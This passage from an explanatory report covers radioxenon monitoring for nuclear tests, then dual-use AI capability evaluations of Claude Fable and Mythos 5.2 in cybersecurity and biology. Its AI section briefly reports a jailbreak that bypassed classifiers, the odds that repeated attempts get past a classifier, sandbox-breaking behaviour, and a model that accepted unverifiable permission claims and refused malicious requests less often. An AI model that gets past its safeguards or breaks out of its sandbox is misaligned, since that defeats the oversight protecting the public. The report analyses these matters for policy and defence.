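| Number of explosions | 136 | 288 |
| Escape of gas | 10% after 24 hours | 0.92% at once |
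| Xe-133 | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ Bq | 3.3 × 10¹¹ Bq |
| Xe-133m | 6.5 × 10¹³ Bq | 2.3 × 10¹² Bq |
| Xe-131m | 3.5 × 10¹¹ Bq | 2.4 × 10⁸ Bq |
| Xe-135 | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ Bq | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ Bq |

The underground release would be much easier to detect than the underwater one. With a sensitivity of 10⁻¹⁵ per m³, the underground release would produce nearly 800 mBq/m³ of Xe-133, which few analysts could overlook, while the underwater release would produce about 0.3 mBq/m³, just above what a station can detect.

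Most real underground tests would probably be harder to find than the simulated ones, because Bowyer estimates that they release less than 10¹² Bq, which is hundreds of times below the release the exercise assumed. The simulated underwater explosions release a more realistic amount of Xe-133, but their gas escapes at once and so contains seven times as much Xe-133m as Xe-133. This unusual ratio would help analysts recognize the gas if the station could detect both isotopes.

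A Czech team has since used the exercise to develop methods for estimating a release in the presence of background xenon. Tichý, Šmídl and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of unknown source term based on radioxenon observations*, start from

*y* = *Mx*

This equation applies *C* = *S* × *M* to many samples and release times at once. The list *y* contains the measurements, *x* contains the unknown release in each time interval, and the matrix *M* contains the sensitivities that connect them. If *y* also includes xenon from isotope plants and reactors, the standard solution includes that xenon in the explosion's estimated release and can be badly wrong.

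*Estimation of Xe133 release from activity concentration measurements with background signal* (Tichy, Smidl and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to estimate an explosion's xenon release when civilian sources also contribute to the measurements. One calibrates the model, another simulates the civilian background, and others combine these steps with a search for anomalous measurements. The most advanced version as of September 2025 separates the civilian signal from the explosion's, subtracts the civilian part and estimates the explosion's release from the rest.

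Researchers can check such estimates against the true place and time of the simulated explosions. But a transport model generated the plumes, so a method that relies on a similar model may perform better on them than on a real leak.

### When releases are unknown

For plants that do not report their daily releases, even the annual total may be little more than a guess. The list for the third challenge gave a Chinese and a Pakistani facility the same release, 10¹² Bq a day. It put the NIIAR institute in Dimitrovgrad, Russia, at 5.5 × 10¹² Bq a day, more than three times IRE's average. Maurer and colleagues found that NIIAR and another Russian institute could contribute a large share of the xenon at Stockholm, where the models tended to predict too little.

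Even so, an annual estimate is much better than leaving a plant out, as the first and third challenges both showed.

Station measurements can help improve such estimates. A preprint, *Assessment of the influence of radioxenon releases from radiopharmaceutical isotope production*, uses Xe-133 measurements from Melbourne and Rio de Janeiro to estimate releases from the Southern Hemisphere's isotope plants. It concludes that the Indonesian plant releases xenon constantly, and describes South Africa's releases as the least well known, although they may be the largest in the world. Niang (2025) presented closely related work, *Assessment of the influence of radioxenon releases from civil nuclear activities*, at a CTBTO conference in September.

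With only two stations, such estimates depend heavily on the transport model, and xenon from one plant can be mistaken for xenon from another. The preprint's upper range for the plants' daily releases is useful for judging whether a plant could have caused a detection, but it is too imprecise for subtracting that plant's contribution from a single sample.

Analysts sometimes do not know which facility to consider. In 2024 and 2025, the station at Takasaki in Japan repeatedly recorded high peaks of radioxenon. Ross (2025), of Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, ran the transport model backward from these samples and looked for areas where a release could have contributed to several of them. If one source caused all the peaks, it should lie where the possible source areas for the samples overlap. Each additional peak can narrow the search, but a single leak from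 a test may produce only one or two usable samples.

When a model matches a measurement poorly, it is still difficult in routine work to tell whether a source is missing, the weather data are wrong or the model itself is at fault, as Generoso, Achim and colleagues note in *Atmospheric Transport Modelling (ATM) in support of radionuclide monitoring*. An unexplained excess of xenon is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, such as isotope ratios, samples from neighbouring stations or a seismic event at the right place and time.

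## Choosing which detections to investigate

Between 2012 and 2018, the IDC put 4 per cent of its xenon samples, or about 1.5 a day, in Level C, the category for unusual readings. Most of the 25 systems then in use took one or two samples daily. If all 40 planned xenon stations sampled every six hours, they would take 160 samples a day. At the same rate, 6.4 of those would be Level C.

That could take up most of a review team's time, since Ely and colleagues expected a team to manage only five to ten events a day. But several samples can belong to one event. A plume that takes a day to pass spans two 12-hour samples or four 6-hour ones, and an analyst can examine all four together.

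No practical policy can eliminate either false alarms or missed tests. Analysts could avoid false alarms by dismissing every sample that a lawful source could explain, but they would then have almost nothing left to investigate. Catching every test would require investigating even Level A samples, because a leak can be too weak to cross the decision threshold.

The rarity of tests makes the trade-off worse. Suppose one test a year leaks enough xenon to affect three samples. At 160 samples a day, the network takes 58,400 a year, and a scheme that flags 4 per cent of them flags about 2,340. Even if it catches all three affected samples, it also flags nearly 800 unaffected ones for each. For half of the flagged samples to be affected ones, the scheme could flag only about one in 20,000 unaffected samples.

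Ely and colleagues consider setting the threshold by the number of events that analysts can handle. The number of tests the network might miss would then depend on staffing, but a lower threshold doesn't help if nobody looks at the extra samples. If software flags 20 events a day and analysts have time for seven, the other 13 go unexamined, and analysts may choose the seven arbitrarily.

They also discuss treating a concentration as normal if the station has recorded one at least as high before. This would greatly shorten the list of detections to investigate, but after one large plume from an isotope plant, every smaller reading of that isotope at the station would count as normal.

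### Four kinds of anomaly

In 2024 a group of monitoring specialists proposed judging detections by four kinds of anomaly:

- **Size:** the concentration is high for the station, or the station hardly ever detects the isotope.
- **Persistence:** the station detects xenon in an unusual run of consecutive samples.
- **Location:** the air may have come from a place of interest, such as the site of a seismic event, or from somewhere without a known lawful source.
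- **Ratio:** the isotope ratios do not fit any plausible lawful source.

A detection that is anomalous in several ways gets priority over one that is merely large. A weak detection can also get priority because of its location or isotope ratio, even though the IDC's concentration test would class it as usual. Data from a plant's chimney can then lower a detection's priority.

Persistence is the hardest of the four to interpret. Two or three detections in a row would be unusual on Easter Island but are common at Takasaki in Japan. A very long run suggests an industrial source that keeps releasing xenon. The group did not estimate how often its scheme would miss a test.

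The table applies the four kinds to detections that followed North Korean tests. The group discussed the first three.

| Detection | Size | Persistence | Location | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowknife, October 2006 | Ordinary | Several samples in a row | Fits the test site | One isotope only |
| Takasaki, February 2013 | About the 85th percentile | No clear run | Not established | One isotope only |
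| Takasaki, April 2013 | Above the 95th percentile for both isotopes | Three samples with both isotopes | Fits the test site | Fits a test about seven weeks earlier |
| Takasaki, February 2016 | High | Five samples in a row | Fits the test site | One isotope only |

### The faint signal at Yellowknife

The Xe-133 readings at Yellowknife from 21 to 25 October 2006 add up to about 2.1 mBq/m³. Background readings over a similar period add up to 0.65, which leaves an excess of 1.45. A transport model of a leak from North Korea's test on 9 October predicted 1.25.

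The xenon arrived a day earlier than the model predicted, so the comparison uses the model's figures from one day later. A one-day error is small over more than 7,000 km, but correcting for it afterwards makes the agreement a little less impressive. The isotope plant at Chalk River, about 3,000 km away, was the obvious alternative source, but according to the model, little of its xenon reached Yellowknife during those five days.

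Measurements closer to the test site support this explanation. Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* that xenon provided the only independent confirmation that the explosion was nuclear. They estimated that about 0.7 per cent of the Xe-133 had leaked.

The network detected no xenon from the next North Korean test, in 2009 (CTBTO, 2013), so no rule for choosing among detections could have helped in that case.

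### Takasaki in February 2013

The Takasaki station recorded 0.3 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 nine days after North Korea's test of 12 February 2013, but nobody could link it to the explosion. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency analysed data from stations in Japan and around North Korea, and its *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports no significant sign of a test in the first three weeks.

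A rule that selected only the highest 5 per cent of readings would have excluded this sample. Analysts who knew about the explosion might reasonably have objected, so the 2024 proposal discusses lowering the threshold after a suspicious seismic event. This would add little work at Takasaki, which took about 112 samples in eight weeks. Selecting the top 15 per cent instead of the top 5 would have meant examining about 17 samples instead of six. But the extra attention would not have made the February reading less ambiguous.

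### Two isotopes in April 2013

The stronger evidence came in April. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2018) lists three samples from Takasaki on 7–9 April and two from Ussuriysk in Russia on 12–13 April. All five contained both Xe-133 and Xe-131m.

*Characterization of CTBT-Relevant Radioxenon Detections at IMS Stations*, by Liu, Kalinowski and colleagues, reports that one of the Takasaki samples, collected until 8 April, contained 3.05 ± 0.14 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 and 0.57 ± 0.11 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m. Some papers divide the first figure by the second and get a ratio of 5.35, while others do the reverse and get 0.19.

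Accounts also differ on the time since the test. The 2024 proposal gives 53 days, Liu and colleagues 54.5, and the CTBTO 55. The dates 7–9 April were 54 to 56 days after the test, so 53 is slightly too low.

De Meutter and colleagues describe the ratio of the two isotopes as exceptional for the stations, but it was ordinary for Takasaki, where only the concentrations were unusual. Excluding xenon from the Fukushima accident, the usual background in Liu and colleagues' Takasaki data from July 2011 to April 2013 never included such high concentrations of both isotopes at once.

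One published count makes joint detections look much rarer than they probably are. Of 6,850 Takasaki samples taken between February 2013 and January 2023, 1,886 contained Xe-133 and 328 contained Xe-131m, but only 11 reportedly contained both. If the two isotopes occurred independently, the expected number would be

1,886 × 328 / 6,850 ≈ 90

Lawful sources often release both isotopes together, so the true number should be even higher. Xe-133 interferes with the measurement of Xe-131m, which may hide some joint detections, but it is unlikely to hide seven out of eight. The figure of 11 may refer to a narrower group of samples, or it may be a mistake.

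High readings give a more useful comparison. Of the 730 samples taken at Takasaki in a typical year, about 18 have Xe-133 in the range seen in April 2013, and about 30 have at least 0.25 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m. If the two isotopes varied independently, both conditions would be met in the same sample about 18 × 30 / 730 ≈ 0.7 times a year. Three such samples in a row are therefore unusual, though less so than three separate coincidences, because a single plume can account for all three.

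### What the April ratio can date

Analysts can use the falling Xe-133/Xe-131m ratio to estimate how long ago the fission happened. Liu and colleagues calculated 47.3 ± 2.5 days for a uranium explosion and 45.5 ± 2.4 days for a plutonium one. They call these results close to the actual time, but their 95 per cent range for uranium, 41.7 to 51.7 days, excludes it.

The quoted errors cover only the measurement. The ratio has an uncertainty of about 20 per cent and halves roughly every 9.4 days, so the date is uncertain by about

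9.4 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 2.5 days

The calculation also assumes that the xenon stayed with its parent iodine throughout. If they separated earlier, the ratio would have taken longer to fall to 5.35. In the 2024 proposal, the measurements fit the date of the test if separation happened after about ten days on average. But the researchers already knew the date and could look for a separation time that matched it, so the ratio is consistent with the test but does not date it independently.

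A reactor that had shut down about 30 days before the detection could have produced the same ratio, but only if it was near the station and held its gas for 10 to 30 days. A reactor that had started up the day before could also have produced it, but Takasaki should then have detected Xe-135 and Xe-133m. The 2024 group found little support for either explanation.

When the CTBTO announced the detection on 23 April 2013, it said that the xenon "could be attributed" to the test and that its experts were still ruling out other sources. They had no information about a reactor release that would explain it.

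### More than one release

The samples from Takasaki and Ussuriysk probably came from different releases. Liu and colleagues drew a decay curve through each station's ratios, with a band for the uncertainty, and the two bands did not overlap. Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, also concluded that the observations required more than one release. They estimated that each release contained 7 × 10¹¹ Bq of Xe-131m, about 1 to 10 per cent of what a 10-kiloton explosion would produce.

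Some Level B samples from Takasaki fitted the decay curve of the three Level C samples, and transport modelling linked them to the same possible source areas. An investigation limited to Level C would have excluded these samples. Level C may be a sensible place to start, but analysts investigating an event also need the ordinary samples and the non-detections.

De Meutter and colleagues used transport modelling to search the northern hemisphere for places where a release could explain the Xe-133 measurements. They found two likely regions, one covering roughly North Korea, including the test site, and the other near the border between China and Mongolia.

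The choice between them depended partly on how much weight the method gave to low concentrations, which may be mostly background. When the parameter controlling this weight had a very small value of 0.01 mBq/m³, the method identified the border region as the most likely source, but at 1 mBq/m³ it identified the area around the test site. The team considers values between 0.1 and 1 mBq/m³ most suitable. When the team set nearly all the low readings to zero, the likely area around North Korea also shrank towards the test site.

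The team then repeated the search 500 times, each time with a random three-quarters of the 57 observations. Both regions remained, so neither depended on a few odd samples. The team needed the known time and place of the explosion to choose between them with confidence.

### One isotope in 2016

The evidence for a nuclear test is much weaker when only one xenon isotope is detected, as happened in 2016. About six weeks after North Korea's test of 6 January that year, Takasaki recorded high Xe-133 in five consecutive samples but no other xenon isotope. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, found that a delayed leak from the test site could explain the readings.

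The size of a detection alone was little help in identifying its source. In 2015 the median Xe-133 reading at Takasaki was 0.151 mBq/m³, and 95 per cent of readings were below 0.547. Six events that year exceeded 1 mBq/m³, but the team could not link any of them to North Korea.

The team also calculated how much Xe-131m should have accompanied the Xe-133 if it came from the test:

| Sample | Expected Xe-131m (mBq/m³) | Minimum detectable (mBq/m³) |
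|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The failure to detect Xe-131m is therefore not evidence against the test. A SAUNA III can detect about 0.15 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m, so it might have found the isotope in the first three samples and allowed analysts to calculate a ratio.

De Meutter and colleagues rejected a single civilian source because no source releasing up to 10¹² Bq a day could reproduce the measurements. This limit is low, since some isotope plants have released several times as much. When the team raised the limit to 10¹³ Bq for a possible explosion, a release from the test site could reproduce the measurements, but so could one from anywhere in a long band through China and along the Mongolian border into Russia. The team knew of no civilian source in that band large enough to explain the xenon, so the argument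 depends on how complete its knowledge of sources was.

### The repeated peaks of 2024 and 2025

The repeated peaks at Takasaki in 2024 and 2025 were much larger. Radioxenon reached tens of mBq/m³, 10 to 20 times the usual level at comparable stations, though far too little to harm anyone. In *Coincidence source localization by backward atmospheric transport modelling*, Ross, Brander and Hupe (2026) found that the possible source areas overlapped around Yongbyon, the site of North Korea's main nuclear complex, and excluded the nuclear test site as the origin of the recurring detections.

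These episodes would rank higher by size than any detection that analysts have linked to a North Korean test, and they come from a country that has tested nuclear weapons. Their location lowers their priority as signs of a test, but only because the model can distinguish two places roughly 300 km apart at a distance of about 1,000 km.

The peaks could also hide a real test. Ross and colleagues call this a "blinding effect" and are studying it by modelling hypothetical releases from the test site. If a leak added 3 mBq/m³, about as much as in April 2013, to a plume of 30 mBq/m³ from Yongbyon, the total would rise by only 10 per cent, well within the error of the transport models. To identify the leak, analysts would need an unusual isotope ratio, or a day when the wind came from the test site but not from Yongbyon.

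The finding also weakens the reasoning used in 2016. Even if a model traces Xe-133 to North Korea, the gas may have come from Yongbyon rather than the test site, although nothing shows that Yongbyon released this much xenon in 2016.

### Comparing detections with known plants

In September 2025, Sarathi and colleagues presented methods for checking whether typical releases from known civilian facilities could plausibly explain a reading, instead of comparing it only with the station's earlier readings.

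Suppose a station's Level C threshold is 2.2 mBq/m³, and it measures 1.0 on a day when a transport model predicts only 0.1 from all known plants. The sample is Level B, but most of its xenon is unexplained. On another day the station measures 5.0 and the model predicts 3 to 8. That sample is Level C, but it has a likely lawful source.

Sarathi and colleagues say the approach shows promise for finding anomalies among historically normal readings. It also avoids one weakness of the levels, since a new plant would not raise the threshold for xenon arriving from elsewhere. But it depends on the list of plants and their typical releases. An unlisted source, such as the one near Yongbyon, would look anomalous every time.

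Secrecy may also be an obstacle. The PNNL report *Categorization of Radioxenon* (Keller, 2012) relays a warning that a database of the world's known sources would become classified even if every entry was unclassified. Analysts would then have to run the comparison on classified computers.

### Setting alarm levels with simulated tests

*Tuning alarm levels for Xenon isotope detection* (Kimstrand, Ringbom and colleagues, 2025) uses a Swedish program called NEMOS to simulate how xenon from an explosion travels through the atmosphere to a station. The researchers combine these simulations with past IMS data and published isotope-ratio tests to look for alarm levels that catch real events without too many false alarms.

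Past samples show how many false alarms a threshold would cause, assuming that none of the samples came from a test. The simulated explosions show how many tests it would miss. Suppose that lowering the threshold adds 300 false alarms a year and catches four more out of 100 simulated leaks. Each additional percentage point then requires 75 more investigations a year. Knowing this figure, governments could still disagree about whether to lower the threshold.

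The price depends on the size of the simulated leaks. If most of them are large, almost any threshold will seem to work.

### Machine learning

Machine-learning programs can learn from examples how to combine concentrations and ratios, instead of relying on a fixed line or threshold. Keller describes an early comparison from 2010 of several such methods, including neural networks and decision trees. The methods outperformed a straight dividing line where the xenon background was high. However, the researchers trained and tested them on simulated data, and Keller notes that they had not yet been shown to work on the hardest cases, which are isotope plants and samples without detectable Xe-131m.

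*Novel Radioxenon Event Classification Method Based on CatBoost* (2023) describes a more recent classifier that Zhao, Li and colleagues built at China's national data centre in Beijing. CatBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. The team modelled its data on a decade of IMS measurements and the isotope ratios expected from explosions. The program sorts samples into two classes using dozens of features, such as the four isotope concentrations, their ratios and which isotopes the station detected.

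Zhao and colleagues' conference summary gives no error rates. Analysts need separate rates for false alarms and missed tests, for weak leaks as well as strong ones, and a single accuracy figure would not provide them. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent samples would produce about 580 false alarms a year in a network taking 160 samples a day. In a year with three samples from real tests, a program that never flagged anything would miss all three and still be more than 99.9 per cent accurate.

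*Particulate Filters from the IMS Based on Machine Learning* (2025) describes a program trained on more than 200,000 spectra from particle filters to recognize which station each came from. It reached 95 per cent balanced accuracy, an average in which every station counts equally. A filter that looks unlike its station's usual ones may deserve attention. But with 80 stations each producing one filter a day, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about four misattributed filters daily. The accuracy figure also does not show how many filters from a real test the program would pick out.

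Machine learning can also reduce the workload by grouping related detections, without judging whether they are suspicious. Sweden's xenon systems produce around a dozen detections a day, and analysts have traditionally grouped them into plumes by hand. *Radioxenon sample association using a machine learning approach* describes a program that predicts whether two detections belong to the same plume, using their Xe-133 concentrations, the paths of the air, the time between the detections and the distance between the stations.

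If 12 detections come from three plumes, analysts have three cases to investigate instead of 12. But if xenon from a test arrives at about the same time as xenon from a plant, the program could assign both to the same plume. None of those four comparisons involves isotope ratios, so analysts would still have to check whether the ratios within each group are consistent with a single source.

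## AI test results that fit both permitted and prohibited uses

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as finding flaws in programs or answering questions about viruses, and score the results, sometimes against human experts. A high score shows skill at those tasks but not what people will use the skill for, much as a xenon reading alone does not show whether the gas came from an isotope plant or a bomb.

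In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. In biology, advice on why an experiment failed can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Testing an AI only on harmful tasks would not avoid this overlap, because the skills would still have lawful uses.

Existing laws and treaties ban certain acts, such as breaking into computers or making biological weapons, whether or not AI is used. No treaty yet prohibits an AI capability, so a capability can be "prohibited" only in the sense that a proposed agreement would ban it.

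### One model, two products

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

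The safeguards include classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research. A less capable model answers instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology.

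Without safeguards, Fable and Mythos would get the same score on any test, apart from random variation. A test of Fable as customers receive it measures the model and its safeguards together. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 for Mythos. It lists only the Mythos score for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. If Anthropic had used Fable for these, some answers would probably have come from the older models.

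The gap was larger in the previous version, from September. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on the Terminal-Bench test, although the two had identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the loss to the cybersecurity safeguards, even though the test involved no cybersecurity.

Users have also mistaken safeguards for a loss of ability. Fable 5, the first version, became unavailable under US export controls soon after its release in June. When it came back, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Testing only the public version can therefore underestimate what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights.

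### Finding security flaws

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test uses 1,829 published security flaws. (A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of such flaws.) CyScenarioBench tests models on cybersecurity scenarios. The table compares three models on both tests and on protein design, with the safeguards on Opus 5.5 switched off.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
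| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Mythos 5.2 found about 1,640 of the known flaws, about 150 more than Opus 5.5. The flaws were public, so the models' training data may have included information about some of them. Anthropic also lists a score of 61 per cent on CyScenarioBench for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' models faced different tasks, so the 15-point gap may mean little. Anthropic gives no human score for either test, so the results show progress from one model to the next but not how the models compare with professional security researchers.

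Flaws in software that people use today are better evidence. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described a year of work with successive Claude models, each of which left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec also relays an unnamed security firm's report that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Neither account is independent, because Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and the security firm can't be questioned without a name. Both accounts describe defensive work, but an attacker could have used the same list of bugs to break in.

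Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report published with the models, concludes that they had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any the company had released. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in its own *System Card* (2026). Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive capabilities.

A model can become good at cybersecurity without being trained for it. Anthropic wrote that any cybersecurity skill in another model, Claude Sonnet 5, probably came from its general abilities. A coding assistant that can repair code can also find weaknesses in it.

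Anthropic has tried to draw a line between tasks instead. Since version 5.1, Fable has let all users search source code for flaws, while blocking the creation of exploits. This allows much useful defensive work, but the line does not match users' purposes, because an attacker can search the published code of a widely used program and a defender sometimes needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

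### Biology tests and human experts

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory virology, many with images. Experts scored 0.221 on average, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, about 2.6 times as high. Small differences between models on this test mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order.

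Anthropic worked with the company Dyno Therapeutics on a second test. The model receives RNA sequences and their scores, but not what the scores measure. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, with a limit of two to three hours. The models had two hours with computing tools and eight attempts each.

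On average, Mythos 5.1 did better than 90 per cent of the people at prediction and better than 75 per cent at design. In one attempt at prediction, it beat the best person. The sequences are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in that job market.

Another Dyno test measures how well a model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus shell will still assemble correctly. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapy, so the skill has medical value. Anthropic also counts both Dyno tests as evidence on whether a model could help develop new biological weapons. It describes each as an early, "necessary but insufficient" sign of that ability.

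The company has used a protective task to study weapons risk. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant-disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. If the generalists matched the specialists, the model might also replace scarce expertise in harmful work.

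The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was spotting technical problems the model had missed. With only five teams, the result is at most suggestive.

Teams using Mythos 5.2 did a similar exercise with two tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

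### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Much of the evidence that the model helped in these exercises is opinion. Of the 16 participants in the virus task, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model, but no group attempted the task without it. A randomized trial measures the model's effect more directly.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

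Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Leading models were already outperforming experts on question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which would have suggested a large effect.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models had not substantially increased the number of novices who completed complex procedures but may have helped modestly.

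The participants' chat records suggest some reasons for the gap between test scores and practical help. Models get well-formed questions in a test, but a novice has to know what to ask. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials for a harder task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

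So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, the difference would have been statistically significant only if about 13 of the 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks, which is two and a half times the rate in the other group. The trial is strong evidence that test scores exaggerated the practical help novices got from AI in 2025. The models it tested are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

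*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. Unlike a test of the model alone, this design can show whether novices get good answers from a model, but it does not cover laboratory work.

### Thresholds and what they trigger

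Developers use such evidence to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level at which they promise stronger protections. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | What the model could do | Judgement on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Treated as crossed |
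| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | Not crossed |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar schemes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had "High" and "Critical" levels, and Google DeepMind used the term "Critical Capability Levels".

Anthropic can still release a model that crosses the CB-1 threshold. It applies real-time classifiers to such a model, limits on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to jailbreaks (ways of getting around safeguards) and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic judges that these measures keep the catastrophic risk low, though not negligible.

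The threshold on two long virology tasks is 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test is the experts' average score. There is no formula for determining from these results whether a model has crossed CB-1. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed it, so it assumes that its most capable models have.

The model passed the thresholds on both Dyno tests for CB-2, but Anthropic still decided that it fell short of CB-2. Experts who tried to use it for harmful planning found that it rarely had new ideas, accepted weak plans too readily, sometimes misrepresented published findings and presented guesses as firm figures. The biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saved an expert meaningful time. Most of this testing used a version without the usual training to refuse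 harmful requests, because refusals would have looked like a lack of ability. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were worse in that version, which makes its conclusion a little less certain.

Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these reports, agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but objects that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then relies on judgement, without saying what score would have changed the decision. Asking for a number is reasonable, but a fixed number could be worse than judgement if the tests measure the wrong thing. A rule based on the Dyno marks would have put Mythos 5.1 over CB-2 despite the failures that experts found.

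Anthropic can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Revisions may be sensible as knowledge improves, but an outsider then has to check whether a model passed because it was safe or because the threshold had moved. The thresholds have some connection to the law, since they also appear in the framework Anthropic uses to comply with California's AI transparency act and the European Union's code of practice.

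### Judging by capability

The main argument for regulating capability is that evaluators can measure it before release. Misuse can be seen only after release, if at all, and safeguards may fail. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the export controls on Fable 5 followed the discovery of a jailbreak. When the model became available again, a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

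Repeated attempts can get past a classifier even if it rarely fails. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might close the account after so many attempts, but someone who stole the model's weights could run it without any classifier.

Access can also widen quickly. Anthropic first restricted this class of model to a handful of organizations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Businesses outside the approved organizations can also use Mythos 5.2 itself, through a product that scans code for flaws, if they have a Claude Enterprise subscription. People who favour capability limits can argue that a rule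 based on today's access may soon be out of date.

### Judging by use, access and safeguards

A limit on capability would also block the benefits. If skill at finding flaws comes from general skill with code, limiting it would in effect restrict all advanced programming models, including those that Mozilla uses to protect Firefox. The limit would soon affect ordinary products too, since Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, overtook Mythos 5.1 in cybersecurity within three weeks. It would also treat Fable, Mythos and a copy of the same weights on a criminal's computer alike, although the risks are very different.

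Arms control has a precedent for judging by purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans having dangerous microbes in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a microbe that would be banned in a weapons programme.

With AI, however, it is hard to tell a user's purpose from a request. A security professional and a criminal can type the same words, and the criminal can claim to have permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In tests without the extra safeguards applied to customers' requests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic's verification programmes avoid some of this difficulty by checking the organization instead of each request.

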